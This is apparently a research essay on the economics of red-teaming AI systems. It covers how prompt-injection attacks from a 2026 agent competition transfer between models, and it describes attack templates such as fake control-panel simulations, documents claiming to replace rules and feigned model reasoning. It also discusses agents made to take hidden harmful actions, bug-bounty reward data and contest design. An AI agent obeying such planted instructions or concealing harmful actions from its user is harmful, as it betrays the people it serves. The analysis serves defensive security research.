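An attack that succeeds against one target can save work on others. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues measured this in a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Participants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the AI system take a harmful action without revealing it in its answer to the user. For example, an email might make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary.

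The researchers then looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three of the 41 scenarios. They found five.

| Template | Scenarios | Models | Successful attacks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretend simulation with a control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| A decorated list of high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
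| Invented settings for the model's ethics | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless text followed by commands | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

One person supplied all 63 attacks in the simulation family, changing only a few words to fit each scenario, so the 63 breaks arguably exploit one flaw. Each of the next three templates also came from one person. Without these four people, the competition might have missed the four templates that worked in the most scenarios. Nine people contributed to the last family, either because they arrived at the same idea separately or because they already knew the technique.

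To test transfer, the researchers reran each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the more vulnerable models, they worked 25% to 64% of the time.

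An hour spent attacking a strong model therefore seems to produce something more reusable than an hour spent attacking a weak one. At the low end of the range, 44%, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of five such attacks breaks another model, if their successes were independent. Attacks built on the same template probably fail together, so the real chance would be lower.

Attacks often failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was at least 50%. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is therefore about as high as one could expect from such unreliable attacks.

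Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but there are more mundane explanations. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, so they may have perfected some attacks on weaker models before trying them on Opus 4.5, and those attacks would still work on the weaker models. Opus 4.5 also failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. If those were the easiest to attack, attacks in them would succeed more often on every model. With only 44 attacks, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

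These transfer rates affect what organisers can safely publish. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They gave the full set to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. They publicly released only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

### How payment rules affect sharing

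Whether testers share a finding depends partly on what it would cost them. In the OpenAI test described in the previous section, Guo and colleagues split a prize, usually $510, equally among the workers who succeeded. The table compares this with two other ways to pay the same $510, assuming nobody else succeeds.

| Who gets the $510 | Ana gives Ben a complete attack | Ana and Ben each have half of an attack |
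|---|---|---|
| The first person to report it | Ana could lose all $510 if Ben reports first | Whoever hears the other half can take all $510 |
| Everyone who succeeds, in equal shares | Ana's payment falls from $510 to $255 | Each goes from nothing to $255 |
| Ana and Ben's team, whoever succeeds | Neither person's payment changes | Each goes from nothing to $255 |

As Guo and colleagues intended, the equal split reduces the payment of anyone who gives away a complete attack. But it also gives people who are stuck a reason to combine their ideas, and it doesn't prevent side deals. If one other worker has already succeeded, Ana would receive $255 by succeeding alone. Sharing her attack with Ben would reduce her payment to $170, but the two of them would receive $340 in total, so they could agree on a split that left both better off.

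Bug bounties commonly pay only the first reporter, which discourages hunters from pooling their work. If two hunters each have half of an attack, either one risks losing the reward by describing their half to the other, unless they trust each other or have agreed in advance to share it. The rule also encourages people to report quickly, which is valuable when real attackers may be looking for the same flaw. A bounty manager could keep this benefit and allow more collaboration by accepting joint reports and paying something for partial attacks.

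When a name appears next to a target on a public leaderboard, other participants learn that the target can be broken, even if nobody explains their methods. This may persuade them to keep trying, or draw them away from targets that nobody has broken. If rank depends on the number of breaks, participants also have a reason to keep their methods secret until the contest ends.

Small details of a contest can also affect how easily participants share what they learn. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases so that people wouldn't favour particular models. This probably also made it harder to exchange tips, since "this works on model C" would mean something different to each person.

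### The cost of coordination

Even if the rules encourage sharing, people need time to talk. Suppose a search takes W hours of work, which n people can divide equally, and each person spends h hours keeping up with each of the others. The time until they finish is:

T = W/n + h × (n − 1)

Adding people reduces the first term and increases the second. T is lowest when n is the square root of W/h. For 400 hours of work and one hour per colleague, the best team size is 20.

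| People | Hours until finished | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 84 | 420 |
| 10 | 49 | 490 |
| 20 | 39 | 780 |
| 40 | 49 | 1,960 |

A team of 20 finishes fastest, but its members spend nearly half their time on coordination. A team of 10 takes 10 hours longer but uses 290 fewer person-hours. A funder with a fixed budget would usually prefer the team of 10, while one with an urgent deadline might choose the team of 20.

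*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses a similar model for general work with AI assistants, but adds a term for the time people need to integrate their colleagues' work, which grows with each person's output. With Liang's illustrative values, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18 when AI makes each person ten times as productive, partly because less human work remains to be divided and partly because there is more output to integrate. A red team whose members use AI to write attacks could have a similar problem if people still have to read all the results.

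The simple model assumes that the amount of work is fixed, that people can divide it evenly, that everyone talks to everyone, and that each conversation takes the same amount of time. It also counts talking only as time lost. In the cipher example, talking makes the break possible, so a team that minimised T could finish quickly without finding the break.

Splitting into smaller groups saves time. Forty people in four groups of ten would finish in 19 hours if the groups never spoke to each other. But if exactly two of the 40 each hold half of an attack, and the groups are formed at random, the chance that those two are in the same group is only 23%. A shared log or a coordinator who moves between the groups could help, though somebody still has to read the log and notice that the two ideas fit together.

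### Testing the effect of sharing

None of the studies above compares people who share with similar people who work alone. Guo and colleagues' workers all attacked separately, and the participants in the prompt injection competition chose how to work. In bug bounties and CTFs, people choose their teammates, so a team's success may reflect its members' skill rather than their collaboration.

A controlled test would randomly assign testers to groups of five under three conditions. In the first, the five would work alone throughout. In the second, they would share everything from the start. In the third, they would work alone for the first half and then share. Everyone would get the same instructions and number of hours, and the same hourly pay so that prizes didn't affect their willingness to share. Each group would attack its own unrepaired copy of the target.

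The researchers would pool the results of each set of five people who worked alone and compare them with the results of the groups that shared. Judges who didn't know which condition a report came from would decide which reports describe the same flaw. The researchers could compare the number of distinct flaws, the time to first break and the overlap between members' findings. Sharing might well improve one of these and worsen another. For example, groups that shared might reach their first break sooner but find fewer distinct flaws.

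The test would need to be fairly large. By the formula for independent attackers, five people working alone would break about 46% of the tasks on OpenAI's retrained model. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60%, the researchers would need about 200 results per condition, for example from 20 groups of five that each attack ten tasks. That is 100 people per condition and 300 in all, compared with the 127 whom Guo and colleagues hired. The test would probably need somewhat more people than that, because a group that does well on one task is likely to do well on others.

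## What higher rewards buy

The owner of a bug bounty sets the reward but can't set how many hours people work for it. A higher reward can attract new hunters, lead existing ones to work longer, or shift their time from easy targets to hard ones.

Suppose a hunter could earn $50 an hour doing something else. An easy flaw that pays $400 and takes 4 hours on average is worth $100 an hour, so the hunter already looks for flaws like it. A hard flaw that pays $5,000 but takes 200 hours is worth only $25 an hour. If the owner triples both rewards, the hard flaw is worth $75 an hour, which is enough to keep the hunter working once the easy flaws run out. For the easy flaws, the owner mostly pays more for what people were already finding.

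Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in finds / percentage change in reward

At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings 20% more finds. This elasticity can be low even if hunters respond to money, because for small changes it equals the elasticity of effort multiplied by the scaling exponent. If a 10% higher reward brings 4% more hours and the exponent is 0.5, hunters find only 2% more flaws.

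The owner also pays the higher reward for flaws that people would have reported at the old reward. If the reward is R, one extra reported flaw costs the owner about R × (1 + 1/elasticity). That is six times the reward at an elasticity of 0.2 and 1.2 times at an elasticity of 5.

### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024, Google substantially changed the rewards in its main bug bounty for the first time since 2013. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important products hardly changed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results using Google's internal data for 2023 and 2024. It counted distinct flaws instead of reports and excluded finds from special grants and events, which left 957 flaws from 487 researchers.

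The average number of flaws found rose from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, or 37%. The difference is statistically significant, but it could partly reflect a trend that had already begun. The researchers therefore fitted trend lines to the months before and after the July 2024 change, and tested for a jump in the count and a change in slope. For all flaws together, neither was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.095 for the jump and 0.090 for the slope). With only six months of data after the change, these tests could easily miss a real effect. A sudden jump was also unlikely because flaws can take months to find.

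The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. "Tier 0" covers the most sensitive systems, and "high merit" means Google's reviewers rated the report exceptionally good.

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws per month | Elasticity | 95% interval | Significant in the trend tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 | Neither jump nor slope |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 | Neither jump nor slope |
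| High merit | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 | Slope only |
| Tier 0 | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 | Both |

The Tier 0 interval is wide because the starting count was small. The monthly averages imply six such flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If the first count had by chance been three, the elasticity would have been about 15, and if it had been ten, about 4. There were 27 high-merit reports in the 18 months before the change and 34 in the six months after it.

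Calculating elasticity from percentage changes also exaggerates large increases from a small base. The log-ratio method used for scaling exponents gives elasticities of about 2.9 for Tier 0 flaws, 1.6 for high-merit flaws and 0.31 for all flaws. If rewards rose another 10%, an elasticity of 7.24 would predict 72% more Tier 0 flaws, while the log-ratio elasticity would predict about 31% more.

The "reward" in these elasticities is the average amount Google paid per flaw, which depends on which flaws people find as well as on the posted rewards. Wang and colleagues used two other Google bounties, for abuse and open-source software, as a comparison. Posted rewards in those bounties stayed about the same, but the average payment rose by 76% and the number of flaws found rose by 11%. Google also changed the categories in its main reward table in July 2024, so some of the rise in Tier 0 flaws could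 come from relabelling.

Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024. Wang and colleagues counted the two programs as one because they had covered the same products throughout, but the publicity for the launch may also have attracted hunters. If the cloud flaws are excluded, the total no longer rises, but the numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit flaws still do.

Based on the published averages, Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, so each of the 13 extra flaws cost about $11,500, compared with an average payment of $1,507 before the change. The number of flaws scales with spending with an exponent of about 0.23, so doubling spending yields about 18% more flaws. For Tier 0 alone, each extra flaw cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the new average payment of $16,600, because Google had been receiving so few of these flaws that it paid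 little extra for ones it would have received anyway.

### Who responded

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted a report before the change, from newcomers. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after July 2024, but a similar drop occurs in any six-month period as people leave. They still found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than before, which suggests the higher rewards moved their effort towards valuable targets.

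The number of newcomers per month stayed roughly flat, and most never found a flaw. But a small group was very productive, so newcomers made a larger share of all finds than in either the previous six months or the same months of 2023. Sign-up counts alone would not have shown this effect of the reward increase.

The gains in the most valuable categories may not have lasted. Total finds kept growing up to September 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit finds tapered off later that year. Wang and colleagues suggest that such flaws had become harder to find after the burst of finds in late 2024, as one would expect when the target doesn't change. They don't attribute the 2025 figures to the reward increase, because AI tools for finding bugs spread that year and other companies raised their rewards.

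### Earlier estimates

The elasticity of 0.21 for all flaws is close to an older estimate from a very different market. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs from 2014 to 2020. The median bounty was $367, and the median program received four valid reports a month. In the paper's main models, doubling the bounty added about half a report a month, which gives an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2.

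Sridhar and Ng think this elasticity estimate is probably too low, because they couldn't control for severity. Serious flaws pay more but are rarer, so months with high average payments may have fewer reports even if higher rewards encourage hunters. The other results depended on the statistical model. An earlier thesis version, also called *Hacking for Good*, found the same elasticity but concluded that new programs take reports away from existing ones, while the published paper found no significant effect.

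HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care little about price because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters have more options and respond more to money. Google's results fit this account. Raising all rewards modestly therefore probably buys less than raising them a lot for the few targets that need an expert.

Comparing programs with each other is a poor way to estimate elasticity. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, found that a program's average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in its number of reports. They also cite 2013 figures showing that Mozilla typically paid $3,000 for a serious flaw in Firefox and received 63 reports a year, while Google paid $1,000 for one in Chrome and received 167. The browsers also differed in their flaws, their rules and the number of people searching, so these figures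 don't isolate the effect of the reward.

Theory gives conflicting advice about how rewards should change over time. Maillart and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by other researchers, in which the reward rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw, to keep hunters searching as the search gets harder. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang instead consider what the search is worth to a company that loses money if a criminal finds a flaw first. In their model, the best reward for a severe flaw falls as testing before release makes such flaws less likely to remain. When few flaws remain, continuing the search may cost the company more than it is worth. Recognition can also replace some of the cash in their model, where an extra dollar's worth of reputation for the hunter lowers the company's best cash reward by 50 cents.

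### Bounties compared with salaries

Walshe and Simpson also compared bounties with hiring, using data from around January 2019. The average HackerOne program paid out $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, for 156 valid reports, which is about $540 per report. They put the first-year cost of hiring a software engineer in London at $65,133, including recruitment. The engineer would have to find about 120 valid flaws that year to match the bounty program's cost per flaw.

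The study can't show whether bounties or an engineer would be cheaper, because nobody measured how many flaws an engineer finds. An engineer may also prevent or repair flaws. An ordinary software engineer's salary is also a poor guide to what an expert attacker costs. Sridhar and Ng point out that the bounty figure excludes platform subscriptions, program management and staff time spent checking reports.

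Programs also vary widely around these averages, and one cost nearly $1 million a year. Walshe and Simpson estimate that a typical program receives 13 critical flaws a year. At their average payment of $7,924 for such a flaw, those 13 would cost about $103,000, which is more than the average program's total cost. They took severity and payment from publicly disclosed reports, and this mismatch means those reports can't be typical of all reports.

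### The cost of checking reports

Someone has to check every report, including the invalid ones, and opening a program to everyone creates much more of this work. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hunters as invitation-only ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports.

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data over the internet, shows how much time reviewing bounty reports can take. CoClaw, a website that retells the project's history, relays figures from curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The bounty began in 2019, paid out just over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. By July 2025, AI-written reports were arriving in large numbers, and only about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine. Each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three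 hours to review.

At those rates, checking a report takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours, and the team has to check 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, or 30 to 240 person-hours per vulnerability. Even at $50 an hour, checking would cost $1,500 to $12,000, more than the average bounty.

Stenberg first tried to discourage bad reports while keeping the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

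Junk reports then largely disappeared, but valid ones kept arriving. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all the reporters used AI, now mostly to good effect. If the 5% confirmation rate held throughout 2025, curl was receiving about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as before, without paying any reward.

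This doesn't mean that paying nothing works better than paying. AI tools had greatly reduced the hours needed to find a flaw, so hunters who wanted recognition could earn it in less time. Ending the bounty probably drove away people who submitted guesses hoping for money, but better AI models may also have improved the reports.

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. If each still took 1.5 to 12 person-hours, a team of about seven volunteers and staff would together have needed at least 10 hours a week to handle them, and possibly more than 80.

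The project closed its intake for all of July 2026, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls possibly its best decision in a long while. It received seven submissions in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, although the maintainers had feared an avalanche (Stenberg's weekly email, August 8, 2026). The team paused its assessments again a few days before the next release, in September, which came with ten published vulnerabilities (Stenberg's weekly email, September 5, 2026).

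Google has far more staff but took a similar step on October 1, 2026, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. It plans to give an update on a redesigned program in early 2027. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It had warned in March about reports of hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Wang and colleagues had used this bounty as one of their two comparison programs because its rewards were stable.

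### Rules that deter bad reports

Other programs have stayed open but made reporting harder. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, list the main changes:

- GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw.
- Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment.
- Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.
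- The Node.js project blocks newcomers who have no track record on HackerOne.
- Bugcrowd, which saw its queue grow by 334% in three weeks, permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk.

These rules take time or money from honest hunters too, but not from criminals, who never file reports. Oyama and colleagues modeled this trade-off by adding the cost of checking reports to the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. The company saves on checking and bounties but suffers more attacks. It gains overall only if checking costs exceed a threshold, which is higher for companies that would lose more from a breach.

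The example's numbers are illustrative. The model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. It also assumes the company keeps its bounty fixed. In the main example, a company free to adjust its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it could already reduce the number of hunters by lowering the bounty.

Oyama and colleagues also give a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if it saves more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. The test assumes the worst case, in which criminals exploit every flaw that hunters no longer report. If a rule saves $200,000, the company receives four fewer valid severe reports, and a breach costs $30,000, the most it could have lost is $120,000, so the rule paid off. If a breach costs $100,000, the possible loss is $400,000 and the test is inconclusive.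 It would take a long time to find out from actual breaches. In the main example, a company could detect the drop in valid reports after about 13 reports, but would need to see about 112 breaches to detect the rise in attacks.

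## What jailbreak competitions show

An online jailbreak competition logs every attempt, so researchers can see how breaks accumulate as players keep trying. A bug bounty's records contain only what people chose to report, so they don't show how many attempts failed. Human players also adapt to the target, while a fixed set of test attacks goes out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends contests for this reason in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

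The best-known early contests took place in 2023. In HackAPrompt, players tried to make models print a set phrase at ten levels of difficulty. In Tensor Trust, players wrote a defence for their own account and attacked other people's. At the DEF CON conference that year, visitors had short sessions with chatbots from several companies. The AI security company Gray Swan held its first contest in autumn 2024, with 631 participants, 100,000 attempts on 25 models and $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). Its later contests moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser.

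### Two contests against AI agents

Gray Swan has published detailed results from two of these competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and had 44 scenarios. In one, players had to get an agent that sold medicines to sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at $350 or more each, although it was not allowed to charge more than $35 a vial. Players could type to the agent or, in some scenarios, hide instructions in material it read. New scenarios and models arrived in four waves, roughly one a week. AI judges ruled on each attack immediately, and players could appeal to human judges.

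Dziemian and colleagues ran the second competition, on prompt injection, in late 2025. Players saw an AI agent's conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, then wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was about to read. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer hid the attack from the user.

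| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Breaks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per person | about 900 | 585 |
| Breaks per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money per break | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The last three rows are calculated from the others. The two success rates are similar, but this doesn't mean the models were equally secure, because the second contest allowed only hidden instructions and usually required the agent to conceal what it had done.

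The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7% in one table, but they define it by user session rather than by attempt, and a session may contain many attempts. In the later contest, players saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, about a quarter of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, which is about 3% of all attempts.

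The concealment rule matters even more for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the later contest, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts counted as breaks. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, had a break rate of 0.5%. Only 24% of the attacks that made it act also passed the second judge, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about 17 times Claude's for breaks, but about 8 times for harmful actions, concealed or not. A company worried about stolen files would care more about the harmful-action rate, since the files have been stolen even if the agent mentions sending them.

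### The cost of a break

The few dollars of prize money per break understate the cost of the work, because prizes, like bounties, leave most of it unpaid. In both contests, the prize pool came to about $86 per participant.

Neither paper reports how many hours players worked. If an attempt took one minute on average, including time to think, players in the later contest worked for about 4,500 hours and earned less than $9 an hour. Paying them $50 an hour would have cost about $26 per break, nearly six times the prize money. The same assumptions give 30,000 hours and $24 per break for the spring contest. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the attacks.

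Some players probably accept low pay because a good result can lead to a job. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, reports that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than fourteen winners of its contests. A company that wanted the same work done privately would have no leaderboard or public reputation to offer, so it would have to pay more.

An average price per break is also a poor guide to the price of breaking a robust model. Players made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it roughly 60 times, or once every 200 attempts. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro once every 12 attempts. If each attempt took a minute and labor cost $50 an hour, a break would cost about $167 on Opus 4.5 and $10 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

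### Why breaks rose in a straight line

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the total number of breaks on each model against the number of attempts. The plot was roughly a straight line for all 13 models, so the scaling exponent for breaks was about 1, and late attempts produced breaks at about the same rate as early ones.

Even so, players may have been finding new flaws more slowly than at the start. As in the invented campaign, breaks can rise steadily while players find fewer and fewer new flaws. A player with a working attack could try it on more than 400 combinations of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so changing one word was enough to make an attack count as new.

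The places where the lines bend support this explanation. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the number of breaks began climbing sharply when someone found a template that worked widely. The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models also became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly for the same reason. If 3% of attempts succeed, and players then find a template that works half the time and use it in a tenth of their later attempts, the overall success rate rises to 7.7%. The template adds only one flaw to the discovery curve, but it more than doubles the slope of the curve of breaks for as long as people keep using it.

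Kameron, one of the leading players in the spring contest, who plays as "Clovis Mint", described such a discovery to Croft. He had a method that worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours rewording it without success. He then started again with the much smaller goal of hiding text in a product description that would make the agent call its user "Jessica". This worked, so he knew that the agent was treating his text as part of the conversation. He had a full break within ten minutes of changing his approach.

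Adding new scenarios during the contest could also make total breaks grow almost linearly with attempts when growth would otherwise slow. Suppose that players make 60 breaks in the first block of attempts, 40 in the second and 30 in the third, and that new scenarios are then added and the same pattern repeats over the next three blocks. Within each set of three blocks, total breaks grow roughly as the number of attempts raised to the power 0.7. Over all six blocks, the running total stays within 17 breaks of a straight line from 0 to 260.

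The line might look different if plotted against hours, because players send no attempts while they think. If each new idea takes longer to find than the last but leads to the same number of attempts and breaks, returns fall per hour even though they stay constant per attempt.

### Counting distinct flaws in contest data

The later contest's results don't settle how quickly players found distinct flaws, because there is no agreed way to group the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe the strategies in players' attacks, sorted the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced those to 27 strategies, such as faking the model's own reasoning or claiming an emergency. Depending on the grouping, the 8,648 breaks could represent a few dozen flaws, about a thousand, or several thousand.

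The 27 strategies are probably too broad to count as flaws. An average attempt used about four of them, and most strategies had success rates between 3% and 4.3%. The rates would probably differ more if each strategy corresponded to a real weakness.

Some evidence also suggests that a few copied templates did not produce most of the breaks. The five families of near-identical attacks described earlier contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the 2,679 that the researchers kept for further tests. But they kept at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, which would hide heavy reuse, and their method could miss attacks that reworded an old idea. The number of distinct flaws found per unit of effort was probably falling, but the published analysis doesn't measure how fast.

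A re-analysis of the competition logs could measure this directly. Researchers would order the successful attacks on each model by time, group those that exploit the same flaw, and plot the number of groups against attempts. They should draw a separate curve for each scenario, starting from its release, so that new waves of scenarios don't hide a slowdown. They could also check whether a group grew because one person reused an attack or because several people found it, and use the time stamps to roughly estimate the hours spent.

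Researchers could test whether two attacks exploit the same flaw the way it is done for software, by checking whether one repair stops both. With an open-weight model, they could train a copy to resist one group of attacks and see which others stop working. This would be more informative than comparing the attacks' wording, though training against one attack may also make the model resist unrelated ones.

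The result should be reported for at least two levels of grouping breaks into flaws, because the grouping can change the answer even though the total number of breaks follows the same straight line. For example, a strict reviewer might sort 60 breaks, about as many as Opus 4.5 had, into 30 flaws, 20 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate then gives a 33% chance that the next break exploits a new flaw, and the scaling exponent is 20/30, or 0.67. A more lenient reviewer might sort the same breaks into 10 flaws, three of which appear only once, which gives a 5% chance and an exponent of 0.3.

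The later contest's full data isn't public, but anyone could try the method on the public dataset from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a Microsoft contest in which players attacked an email assistant.

### Coverage as a second measure

Another way to avoid counting the same trick many times is to count the scenarios in which at least one attack on a model succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues' main results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four pilots. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, and against DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 that it faced (it can't process images). They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37, or 35%.

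If the roughly 60 breaks on Opus 4.5 had been spread at random across equally difficult scenarios, players would have broken about 30 of the 37. They broke 13, so some scenarios were much easier than others or players concentrated on a few of them.

The 24 scenarios in which no attempt succeeded are weaker evidence of security than they may seem. Opus 4.5 received about 324 attempts per scenario. With no successes in that many independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence, above the model's overall rate of 0.5%. Attempts by the same person tend to fail for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is greater.

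Coverage also depends on effort. In the spring contest, players broke every model in every scenario, but they made about 1,900 attempts per combination of model and scenario, compared with about 600 in the later contest. The extra attempts could explain some of the difference between full coverage in the spring and partial coverage later. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten, and on a weak model it soon stops being informative. For a strong model, a curve of scenarios broken against attempts would be more useful than the final count, because it would show whether players were still breaking new scenarios when the contest ended.

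Once a contest is over, people can reuse its successful attacks to break models in many scenarios with far fewer attempts. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them. During the contest, players had needed an average of 29 attempts per break.

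### Who found the breaks

The top 50 of the 464 participants in the later contest accounted for about 88% of both attempts and breaks. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 152 breaks each, while the other 414 averaged about 79 attempts and 2.5 breaks.

If the same 50 people led on both measures, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's. Their advantage would then come more from persistence than from skill, although they may also have chosen harder targets. If each attempt took a minute, they worked for about 80 hours each, while the others spent little more than an hour each. An organiser might therefore gain more by keeping ten enthusiasts for another week than by attracting a few hundred more casual participants.

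Experience elsewhere may be a poor predictor of who does best in jailbreak competitions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to chief executive Matt Fredrikson.

Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it. This helps rule out that the weak models looked weak only because more people attacked them. It doesn't rule out a benefit from larger crowds, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, which is too narrow a range to reveal much. The success rate would also stay the same if twice as many people made twice as many attempts and twice as many breaks. The researchers could measure what more people add by calculating the collective rate for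 each crowd size from the logs, as Guo and colleagues could for OpenAI's test.

### How the rules shape the results

The players chose to take part, so they may be more skilled than typical users and less determined than criminals with a specific victim. They could also switch freely between targets. Hiding the model names made it harder to favour particular models, but players could still notice which targets were easier to break. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of nearly 21,000 across the 13 models. Having fewer attempts doesn't necessarily distort its number of breaks per attempt, but it probably lowered the number of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 was broken.

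Attack success rates can also depend on when a model joins the contest. OpenAI's o3 entered the spring contest late, when players already had weeks of practice and a stock of working attacks. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

Prizes for the number of breaks encouraged players to reuse what worked. According to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, half the prize money in the spring contest, $86,000, was awarded through leaderboards for total breaks. The rest rewarded other achievements, including speed and first breaks. Wyatt Walls, another successful player, called the contest "a race" and said his prompts were good enough to work but not best practice.

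The leaders may have run out of targets. Kameron made 924 "unique breaks" and tied for first place, coming fourth on speed. If the leaderboard counted each combination of model and scenario once, a player who broke 21 models in all 44 scenarios would score exactly 924. That player could not raise their score by finding a second flaw in a scenario they had already broken.

A contest's scoring rules affect the data it produces. In LLMail-Inject, teams competed for $10,000 by solving levels that each combined a scenario, a model and a defence. Teams earned bonus points for solving a level early and for solving levels that few others solved, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025). These bonuses give teams a reason to work on difficult targets. A contest that pays for total breaks may leave gaps in the data on those targets.

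Models can respond differently to the same text, so when each attempt is scored only once, an attack that works one time in 20 may succeed by luck, and a good attack may fail. Across thousands of attempts these errors roughly cancel out, so the overall success rate should be about right. They don't cancel out for coverage, because one lucky success is enough for a scenario to count as broken. Running each successful attack ten more times would separate scenarios that were broken by luck from those that break every time.

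The later contest also tested models without some of their usual protection. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off input and output filters, and ran ten of the 13 models without their extended reasoning mode. Real attackers would usually face the filters and know much less about the agent's conversation, but they could also plant instructions in several places or continue over several turns, which the contest didn't allow. The 0.5% to 8.5% range is therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but not for predicting how often attacks on deployed agents will succeed.

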